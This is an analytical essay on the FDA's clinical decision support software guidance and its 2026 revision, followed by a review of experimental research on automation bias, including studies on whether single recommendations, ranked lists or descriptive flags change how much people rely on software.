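Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, took the argument about medical practice further in a July 2023 petition. Evans asked for a "prompt, full investigation" of whether the guidance violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, claiming that the FDA was restricting doctors' professional speech based on its content. According to FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA’s Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment*, Evans said the guidance prevented physicians from fully disclosing critical health information.

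Evans developed the argument in a law journal article, which was summarized on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Evans accepts that doctors seldom need the Constitution to protect what they tell patients, because ordinary health law already does. But Evans argues that decision support software has changed this, and that the FDA departed from limits and procedures in the Cures Act that would have prevented the conflict.

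The FDA denied this petition on the same day as the coalition's. It disagreed that the software's outputs are speech protected by the First Amendment, and added that the guidance would survive constitutional scrutiny even if they were.

Part of Evans's argument has some force. The FDA treats two otherwise identical antibiotic programs differently because of what they show the doctor, which looks like a rule about content. But the guidance doesn't forbid doctors to recommend a particular treatment or give patients particular information. It can only delay a source of information or keep it off the market, so Evans has to show that this restricts what doctors can say.

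A 2026 Supreme Court ruling on conversion therapy strengthened the protection of professional speech, but it probably doesn't resolve this dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion that a prevailing standard of care cannot limit what practitioners may say in future. The opinion excludes the prescription of medication and medical devices from that protection. Evans could cite the first point and the FDA the second, since they disagree about whether a program's advice is speech or the operation of a device.

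### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published the new guidance on January 6, 2026, keeping its legal conclusion but removing most of the explanation for it.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A specific output or directive | Fails Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 3 |
| An option list, ranked or unranked | Can meet Criterion 3 | Can meet Criterion 3 |
| A single output when only one option is clinically appropriate | No exception | Enforcement discretion if the other criteria are met |
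| The claim that a single output may make automation bias more likely | Stated under Criterion 3 | Deleted |
| The definition of automation bias and its two errors | Under Criterion 3 | Under Criterion 4 |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Risk scores and "may exhibit signs" messages | Expressly fail Criterion 3 | Statement deleted; some risk scores appear as examples of enforcement discretion |

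The FDA moved much of its discussion of automation bias, though Arnold & Porter described the discussion as removed. The FDA still defines the bias in the same words and holds that it increases in urgent situations. It also still considers the level of automation, now when deciding whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It removed the sentence comparing single outputs with lists and a later passage warning that a doctor given one specific output might accept it even when it was not the best course.

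Automation bias is a kind of excessive reliance, so it fits more naturally under Criterion 4, which concerns whether the professional relies primarily on the software. Moving it there also meets part of the coalition's objection, because the FDA no longer uses a fact about doctors' psychology to define what counts as a recommendation.

The 2026 guidance, however, gives very little support for Criterion 3. It still holds that software giving a specific output fails "because it is not intended for the purpose of supporting or providing recommendations", but it includes almost none of the explanation the FDA gave in 2022. The most developed defence of this position is now the petition denial's argument from the plural. Covington confirms that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute.

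The deletion doesn't establish that the FDA stopped believing a single recommendation encourages over-reliance. Officials who had just decided to tolerate some single recommendations would have found it awkward to keep a sentence describing their dangers, whether or not they thought it was true. They may also have wanted to separate Criterion 3 from a psychological argument that critics had attacked. The agency kept its preference for lists in every case where more than one option is appropriate, which suggests it still thought the number of options mattered.

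### The reasons given, and the missing public comment

When Commissioner Marty Makary announced the revision and new guidance on wellness products such as fitness trackers, he said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and "promote innovation to keep America first". He also said the changes would encourage innovation with artificial intelligence in medical devices. None of his public reasons concerned automation bias. Both Arnold & Porter and Covington point out that the decision support guidance makes no specific change to the FDA's policy on AI. The revision may still benefit a company whose program gives a single answer, whether the program uses AI or follows a simple chart.

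The revision was part of a wider effort to cut guidance. Arnold & Porter reports that Makary planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health. On January 7, the day after the revision was published, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The corrected decision support guidance of January 29 still lists the withdrawn document among the policies that apply to other software, which suggests that the agency was working quickly.

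The FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the new guidance. Its regulations require it to do so for "Level 1" guidance, the category for more significant changes, unless it determines that prior public participation is not feasible or appropriate. Minor revisions are Level 2 and need no prior comment. Arnold & Porter thinks the size of the changes and Makary's description of them suggest that the guidance is Level 1, and it sees no sign that the FDA made the required determination. Opponents might therefore be able to challenge the guidance under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

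Another possible explanation, according to the firm, is that the FDA skipped the comment period because it didn't consider the revision a major change. The text partly supports this view, since the statutory interpretation stayed the same. But the revision is significant for a company with a single-recommendation tool, because it can determine whether the tool needs clearance.

The FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time, but Covington warns that the agency may not act on them until it next revises the document. In 2024, Cassidy complained that the FDA had made a major policy shift through guidance instead of formal rulemaking. The 2026 revision was also guidance, and it involved the public less than the 2022 version, which followed a published draft.

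Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about programs that give doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation. Under the new policy, the FDA doesn't expect to check how such a program was validated before it goes on sale, if it meets the conditions for enforcement discretion. A doctor can review the reasons for one patient's score, but can't easily tell from them how often the program has been wrong about other patients.

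## What did the missile study cited by the FDA find?

Senator Cassidy asked the FDA in 2024 what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed. The guidance he was asking about cited one source on the subject, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, a six-page conference paper from 2004 by the engineer M. L. Cummings. In 2022 the FDA cited the paper for its claim that users are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. The FDA dropped that claim in 2026 and now cites the paper for the claim that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

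Cummings drew on aviation and military research, including an experiment on redirecting missiles in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, a longer manuscript by Cummings and Guerlain, describes that experiment. The experiment did not compare one recommendation with several or vary how much time people had, so it doesn't directly support either claim for which the FDA has cited Cummings's paper.

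### Which missile should change course?

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile that can hit a target about 1,000 miles away. When Cummings and Guerlain were writing, the Navy was designing a version that controllers could redirect in flight. Some of these missiles would circle until a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that reveals its position when it starts transmitting. A controller would then choose which of up to 128 missiles in the strike to divert.

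Cummings and Guerlain divided this choice into two tasks. The first is to find the missiles that could do the job, by checking things like fuel and warheads. A computer does this well, while a person searching through 128 missiles would soon be overwhelmed. The second is to pick the best of those candidates, and here the controller may have information that isn't in the program. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, or one missile's communications might be failing. A controller who goes straight to the computer's choice may never use that information.

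To find out how much help the computer should give with the second task, they tested students from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces. Seventy students trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz took part in the experiment. They worked on paper grids with a row for each missile and a column for each target. In the new target's column, a number showed the time left to divert each suitable missile. On one version of the grid, three candidates also had a round mark, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm had ranked them by time to impact, the priorities of the missile and its target, and how long the missile could keep circling.

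Each student made one decision with the marks and one without, about five minutes apart, while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. In the marked trial, half the students received intelligence that the algorithm had not considered and that made its top choice wrong, so they had enough information to catch the mistake.

### Faster decisions, but not better ones

Students decided faster with the marks (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). F compares the variation in decision times associated with the marks to the variation that remains unexplained. It tends to be near 1 when there is no real effect, so 37.1 is large. The p-value means that if the marks made no difference, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how many seconds the marks saved, so it is hard to know whether the difference would matter in combat.

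Students with a wrong top suggestion did not take significantly longer than students with a right one. One might expect them to slow down if they had noticed that the intelligence contradicted the marks and puzzled over it. The result fits the idea that some of them never noticed, but it is only indirect evidence.

Overall, the marks had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .222). If the marks had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the experiment would still arise by chance about 22% of the time. This result doesn't show that the marks were harmless, because the comparison combined students who had right suggestions with students who had wrong ones, and an improvement in one group could have cancelled out a decline in the other.

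In the marked trials alone, students chose the correct missile less often when the top suggestion was wrong (p = .024, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the quality of the suggestion made no difference). This is the study's most relevant result on automation bias. Cummings and Guerlain calculated the p-value with the McNemar test, which is meant for paired results, such as two answers from the same person. But each student had only one marked trial, so they were comparing two separate groups, and a suitable test might give a different p-value.

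A bigger problem is that the students with wrong suggestions also had extra intelligence to consider, which may have made their task harder. Some of them might have picked the wrong missile even without the marks. Cummings and Guerlain could have tested this by giving other students the same intelligence with an unmarked grid, but they report no such comparison. They acknowledge that their accuracy results "do not establish cause and effect", though they think the results suggest that the marks induce a bias.

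It was also a very small test of how people use a decision aid. Each student made a single decision with the marks, on paper, about a weapon they had just learned about. They could not learn how reliable the ranking was, whereas a doctor may use the same program for years and come to trust it more or less. Cummings and Guerlain cite research that found similar usability results for paper and computer prototypes, but people can find a display easy to use and still trust it too much.

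The evidence was probably good enough for the researchers' own purposes. They had to design the next prototype of a system that had no experienced users, and a wrong choice could misdirect a million-dollar missile. They decided that the computer would find the feasible missiles and display all of them without ranking them, and they planned to reconsider recommendations after testing that prototype.

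### Both versions were lists

None of the students saw a grid that recommended only one missile. In the FDA's terms, the experiment compared a ranked list with an unranked one, and both can meet Criterion 3. If the marks did mislead students, they did so in a format that the FDA allows.

Three ranked candidates fit level 3 of the ten-level scale of automation best, which would put the whole experiment on the permitted side of the FDA's line between levels 3 and 4. Cummings and Guerlain use different labels. They call the unmarked grid level 1, where the computer gives no help, and the marked grid level 2. But the unmarked grid did give some help, since it showed which missiles could reach the target and how long the controller had to decide. Elsewhere in the manuscript they treat a recommendation of the best three missiles as level 4, which their own table defines as suggesting one alternative.

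The FDA could reply that a ranking misleads people because it draws attention to one option, and that showing only that option would mislead them more. This is plausible, since a student who sees three candidates at least has a chance to notice that the second is better. But it extrapolates from the experiment, and one could equally conclude that the line belongs between ranked and unranked lists, where Cummings and Guerlain drew it for their prototype. Choosing between these conclusions would take an experiment that included a single recommendation.

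The grid also does not fit well with the FDA's 2022 reasoning about lists and complete information. The students had a list and the data behind it on the same sheet of paper. They still made more mistakes when the top suggestion was wrong, though the extra intelligence may account for some of these.

The grid showed how much time remained for each missile. But Cummings and Guerlain had no unhurried comparison group, so their results can't show whether time pressure made students rely more on the marks.

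### Pilots who compared routes and still chose badly

The aviation experiments that Cummings's paper draws on include stronger comparisons. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, to reroute four flights around bad weather. Ten had to sketch their own routes on a map, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer to find a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as each case began.

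The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten took the computer's route. For the Oakland and Albuquerque flights, the count includes any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's.

| Flight | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
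| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Slightly faster, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the Oakland flight, the computer's help was valuable. Four pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map and didn't realise they would face headwinds.

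The San Antonio flight was designed so that the computer would recommend a bad route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route accepted it, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch a route. The difference suggests automation bias, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

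Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic route also worked out routes of a different kind in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several pilots in the automatic group went wrong after drawing a western alternative. They rejected it because it had moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might grow. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

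Layton and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these pilots blindly accepted the computer's advice, and call "overreliant" and "overtrusting" rather shallow labels. They think the software's design shaped what pilots paid attention to. On the Portland flight, for example, pilots who sketched had to choose each leg separately, which led them to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the shorter route came to the storm. Most of the pilots who used the computer's route looked only at the national map.

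This finding counts against the idea that a list of options makes people think. The pilots on the San Antonio flight had alternatives, including some they had drawn themselves, and still compared them badly. Sketching seems to have helped because it made pilots do part of the work, which picking from a finished list may not do. It had drawbacks too, as one pilot sketched a route to San Antonio that went all the way around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

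The automatic version is closer than the missile grid to the software that worried the FDA, because it proposed one new route. But Layton and colleagues compared it with versions that made no automatic suggestions, so they did not test a single suggestion against a list either.

### An aid that was usually right

This literature also includes the experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect advice. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, appears to describe the same study in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

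The aid did not flag six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The missile experiment lacked this kind of comparison, in which both groups face the same events.

The aid also gave six false instructions. The students followed an average of 3.92, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no baseline, because students without the aid received no instructions to follow. The 65% figure shows that students often obeyed the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it, but not how much worse they did than they would have done without it.

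Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events the aid missed, but over all 100 events the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, according to the NASA report. The aid was correct on 88 of the events, so the students who had it did almost as well as the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the study as a serious warning about cockpit design, though the overall scores make the findings less alarming.

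Skitka then tested remedies with 144 more students. Adding a second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Students who learned about automation bias during training made fewer commission errors, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events. Telling students during training that they must check the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

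The aid gave one instruction at a time, so the 65% figure shows that people often accept a single recommendation they could have checked. Skitka's experiments had no lists, so they did not test whether people would have accepted fewer bad suggestions from one.

### Information or instructions

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested a distinction that sounds more like the FDA's. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that gave information about the icing, and nine had a command display that told them what to do about it.

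Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had command displays. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields, including medicine.

This study is better evidence than the missile experiment for being wary of software that tells people what to do. The pilots were professionals, and a group with no aid provided a baseline, although nine pilots per group is not many. But the study supports a distinction between describing a problem and prescribing an action, and the FDA draws a different one. A medical program that reported one diagnosis and left the treatment to the doctor would resemble a status display, but the FDA would consider the diagnosis a specific diagnostic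 output, so the program would fail Criterion 3. A program that ranked four treatments would meet that criterion, even though it would be closer to a command display.

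## Do people over-rely less on a list than on a single recommendation?

In its 2022 argument, the FDA compared a screen that names one drug with a screen that lists several. Those screens can differ in four ways. A list shows more options and may rank them. Its wording may be gentler, since "suitable drugs" is less of an instruction than "give doxycycline". And a doctor can accept a single drug straight away but has to choose from a list, and may look for evidence to do so.

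Any of these differences could affect how much people rely on software, but the FDA's rule depends mainly on the number of options. Researchers have mostly varied one or two of the differences at a time, so we can ask which ones matter. However, the most direct comparisons of one option with several tested members of the public rather than doctors.

### One prediction or ten?

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 600 people in the United States to identify what was in 16 photographs by choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter had no help. The others saw an image-recognition program's single best guess, its ten best guesses in order, or an ordered list that was longer when the program was less certain. They could reject these predictions and search for another label. Every participant earned 25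 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers distorted 12 of the 16 photographs with effects such as snow, frost and blur, which made the program much less accurate on the harder ones. Across all the photographs, people without help chose the right label 41% of the time. The rate was 63% for people shown one guess from the program, 64% for those shown ten guesses, and 66% for those shown the varying list.

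The results behind that average differ greatly between kinds of photograph. The table shows how often people chose the right label and, in brackets, the share of displays that contained that label.

| Photographs | One guess | Ten guesses | Varying list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, shorter varying lists | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
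| Distorted, hard, shorter varying lists | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Distorted, hard, longer varying lists | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

The third row fits the FDA's theory well. The single guess was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people without help, who were right 23.6% of the time. Some who saw it evidently accepted a wrong guess they would have avoided on their own. Ten guesses more than doubled their accuracy.

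In the fourth row, people who saw ten guesses scored lower than people who saw one, and far lower than people without help, who scored 52.2%. The ten guesses included the right label for only a fifth of these photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the ten guesses. A single wrong guess is often easy to dismiss with the photograph beside it, but one of ten guesses will probably look close enough. About 60% of the people with one guess reported browsing the network of labels for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of the people with lists.

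On the undistorted photographs, 95% of the people shown ten guesses never answered from outside the list, while 39% of the people shown one guess always accepted it. Most of that gap arises because the list nearly always contained the right label for these photographs, so people had little reason to look beyond it, whereas the single guess was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

These results may understate the danger of a single recommendation in medicine. Most people can see that a photograph of a dog doesn't show a mop, but a doctor usually can't tell at a glance that an antibiotic is wrong, so a bad suggestion may be harder to dismiss.

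*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from several AI systems at once. People made a judgment, saw the predictions of one, three or five systems, and could then change their answer. On a task about income, people who saw three predictions were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who saw one. On a task about dating, the figures were about 68% and 64%. Seeing five predictions gave no significant improvement over seeing one on either task. People who saw one prediction tended to stress that they had decided for themselves, while people who saw three described being more influenced, especially when all three disagreed with them. Three systems that agree are closer to one recommendation repeated three times than to a list of alternatives, so these results tell us more about how consensus influences people than about how they choose between drugs.

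### Lists that shrink when the program is sure

The varying lists came from conformal prediction, a method for deciding how many answers to show. The developer first picks an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and runs the program on past cases whose answers are known. For each case, the developer notes how much confidence the program gave to the true answer, then sets a cutoff that about 95% of the true answers would pass. For a new case, the program lists every answer that passes:

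C(x) = {y : s(x, y) < q}

Here C(x) is the list for case x, s(x, y) is one minus the program's confidence in answer y, and q is the cutoff. Suppose q is 0.9, so an answer needs more than 10% confidence to make the list. A program that gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20% and asthma 4% would list pneumonia and heart failure. If it gave pneumonia 96%, it would list pneumonia alone.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the guarantee that a list contains the true answer holds on average. A program's lists can contain the true answer for 95% of all patients and still often miss it for an unusual group of them. The rate can also fall below 95% when new patients differ from the past cases, as the distorted photographs did.

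A conformal cutoff would also be one way to decide when alternative diagnoses are "highly improbable", the FDA's undefined condition for showing only one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the length of a list helps. The study gave 450 people one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photograph that appeared for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some people had no help, some always saw three suggestions, and some saw a conformal list, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 suggestions depending on the task. Neither kind of list ranked the suggestions or showed the program's confidence in them, and both were set up to contain the right answer about equally often.

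People were more accurate with lists of varying length than with fixed lists of three on all three tasks (p = .01, .02 and .0008). On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with varying lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. The varying lists helped most when they contained only one answer. Adding two weaker answers to a confident one therefore made people less accurate. This is the complaint that software companies made about "artificial choice" in medical tools, and a good argument for the exception that the FDA created in 2026.

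People also seem to have used the length of a list to judge when to be careful. On the object task, the researchers said the lists contained the right answer 94% of the time. People chose from the fixed lists 97% of the time and from the varying lists 95% of the time. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if people take a long list as a sign that the program's answer is uncertain.

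Cresswell and colleagues had no group that always saw a single answer, so their experiment can't show that varying lists are better than single recommendations. Their figures give some reason to doubt that varying lists are better, because someone who blindly accepted the program's top answer on the emotion and Wikipedia tasks would have done better than the people the program was helping. On the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people using the varying lists.

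An experiment summarised in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) supports the same conclusion. People who had to choose from a program's list did better than people who were free to answer from outside it. The second group sometimes found a right answer that the list had omitted, but more often they got a case wrong when the list contained the right answer. The restriction is reasonable for labelling images, but few hospitals would forbid a doctor to prescribe a drug that the software had left out.

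Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to a patient's breathing failure. The clinicians made these judgments without AI, with all of an AI model's predictions, and with the doubtful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, which would be an omission error. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Software in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions were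 wrong without knowing the true diagnoses.

### The effect of ranking

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of ranking by itself. All the lists in the photograph experiment were in order of the program's confidence, and none of the lists in the experiment with three tasks were. The missile experiment compared ranked with unranked candidates but couldn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

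There are some hints that ranking and confidence scores affect how people use a list. On the easy distorted photographs, people did better with ten ranked guesses than with the varying list, although both always contained the right label. Zhang and colleagues think the confidence scores, which only the ten guesses had, may have helped people choose. Among 26 people who said they trusted the varying list, half reported concentrating on the suggestions at the top. If doctors do that with a ranked list of antibiotics, they are treating it as a single recommendation with a few alternatives. A ranking can still be useful, though. If the program has good grounds for ranking one of four drugs first, a doctor who sees them in alphabetical order loses that information.

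### Do more options make doctors hesitate?

A 1995 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir suggests that having more options can make doctors less likely to change a treatment plan. Doctors read about a patient with hip arthritis who was due to see a surgeon, and could either keep that plan or also start a drug. When the researchers offered one drug, 47% of the doctors chose to try it, but when they offered two, only 28% chose either. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of deciding between the drugs led doctors to keep the existing plan. The review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* lists a similar effect in the experiment's other scenario, where extra options made doctors 35% less likely to choose surgery on a neck artery.

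*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The trial gave 402 American doctors an updated version of the hip case and a new case about back pain. In the new case, a doctor starts to renew a short opioid prescription, and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Some doctors saw one alternative drug in each case, and others saw two or more.

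| Case | One alternative | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hip arthritis | 57.5% chose it | 67.8% chose one of them |
| Back pain | 30.5% chose it | 56.4% chose one of them |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

After adjusting for each doctor having decided both cases, the researchers estimated that offering more alternatives nearly doubled the odds of choosing one (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Extra alternatives would also have raised the share of doctors choosing one if they had been clicking at random. But in the back pain case, random clicking would have pushed that share towards 80% with four alternatives, and it stayed at about 55%, the same as with two.

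Altinger's group also mentions another recent study that failed to reproduce the 1995 result. The concern that option lists paralyse doctors now looks like a poor reason to oppose them, at least when the lists are short and the options are similar.

In the back pain trial, the alert in effect recommended an anti-inflammatory, and doctors were much more likely to prescribe one when it named several. That was probably good for patients, but it raises a different worry. A program that picks the wrong class of antibiotic might also be more persuasive if it lists four drugs from that class. Altinger and colleagues included only reasonable options, so their trial can't show how often doctors would choose from a list of bad ones.

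### Instructions and flags

Wording has a clearer effect. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

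One group in each population had no software, and the rest had advice from a language model. For some of them, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was either prescriptive, telling participants that "our model thinks you should call for police help", or descriptive, telling them only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

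The table gives odds ratios, which show how much a suggestion of police raised the odds that participants would call them. A ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 2.82 would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to about 55%.

| Participants and model | Prescriptive advice | Descriptive flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
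| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Clinicians followed the biased model's instructions about as readily as the unbiased model's, but the biased model's flags had no detectable effect on their decisions. The gap between 2.82 and 0.87 is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that flags prevented discrimination is weaker. The odds of clinicians calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men with biased instructions, and 1.12 times as high with biased flags, but the uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap a good deal.

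Clinicians also gave less weight to the unbiased model's advice when it came as flags, and the other participants may have ignored it altogether. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether flags improved decisions overall. The two styles also differed in what they showed when the model's output favoured medical help. The prescriptive version recommended it, while the descriptive version showed nothing.

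Even so, the result agrees with Sarter and Schroeder's finding that pilots coped better with wrong information about ice than with wrong commands. Both experiments suggest that people find it easier to disagree with a description than with an instruction. This distinction plays little part in the FDA's rule, so software that displayed "high risk of pneumonia" instead of "give doxycycline" might reduce blind acceptance considerably and still fail Criterion 3.

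### Looking for evidence instead of receiving an answer

Some decision aids give no recommendation and only help people examine the evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this approach with three kinds of recommendation. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI model that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations, depending on the group. The last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

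Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistake did. To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts and F is the share of false themes that the person accepts, the two measures are:

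d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means the person demands more evidence before saying yes. If one person accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones, and another accepts 69% of real themes and 7% of false ones, both have a d′ of about 2. They are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but the second person is more cautious, with a c of 0.5 rather than 0.

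People given a recommendation demanded less evidence than people working alone. Their threshold, c, was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 when it came with an explanation, and by 0.21 when they could also explore alternatives, so adding alternatives to a recommendation did not undo its effect. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the subject helped people discriminate but did not prevent the change in threshold.

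Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias, which is perhaps a little harsh. Their participants started out very cautious, with an estimated c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Whether this shift is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An officer who needs less evidence to identify an object as a rocket launcher will miss fewer launchers but strike more lorries. Two displays could therefore produce the same overall accuracy but kill very different numbers of lorry drivers.

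People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. Lists seem to add less time. In the photograph experiment, people with lists took only slightly longer than people with one guess. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect on speed, and on the Wikipedia task people with varying lists were faster than people without help. Another 20 seconds matters little to a doctor planning next month's treatment, but Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto a launch.

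### How much the aid decides

The FDA's distinction is part of a wider question about how much of a decision to automate, on which two experiments disagree. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman used a military command-and-control task to compare an aid that only supplied information with three grades of aid that supported the decision. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), accurate aids of every kind improved performance, but inaccurate ones led people to make worse decisions than they would have made alone. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best. This experiment is the closest there is to military evidence for the FDA's 2022 claim.

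Manzey's group found no such pattern in their own experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Fourteen diagnosed faults without help. The others had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and for some students it also listed the repair steps or carried them out once the student agreed. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

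Six of the 14 students whose aid only gave a diagnosis accepted its wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 whose aid also listed the repair steps and five of the 14 whose aid would carry them out. Only one student working without an aid got that fault wrong. Automation bias was strong in every aided group and didn't clearly depend on how much the aid did, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

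All three aids gave a single diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't contradict the idea that a list of possible diagnoses would have helped. The list of repair steps was a sequence to follow, with no alternatives to choose from. The advice about the fault in the life-support task was also equally specific throughout, whereas Rovira's group varied how specific the advice was.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, and Manzey and colleagues compare their behaviour to looking without seeing. In its 2022 argument, the FDA assumed that a user who considers other information will be safer from a bad suggestion, but these 11 students looked at the other information and still followed the suggestion.

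Experienced professionals can also be influenced, though perhaps less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI model's estimate shown to them. The model made them more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 aided judgments, or 7%, an expert who had first been on the right side of an important 25% threshold moved to the wrong side in agreement with the model. In another 29, the model led an expert to correct a mistake.

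The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgments, including those where the model was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate of following bad advice must be higher. On the other hand, no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

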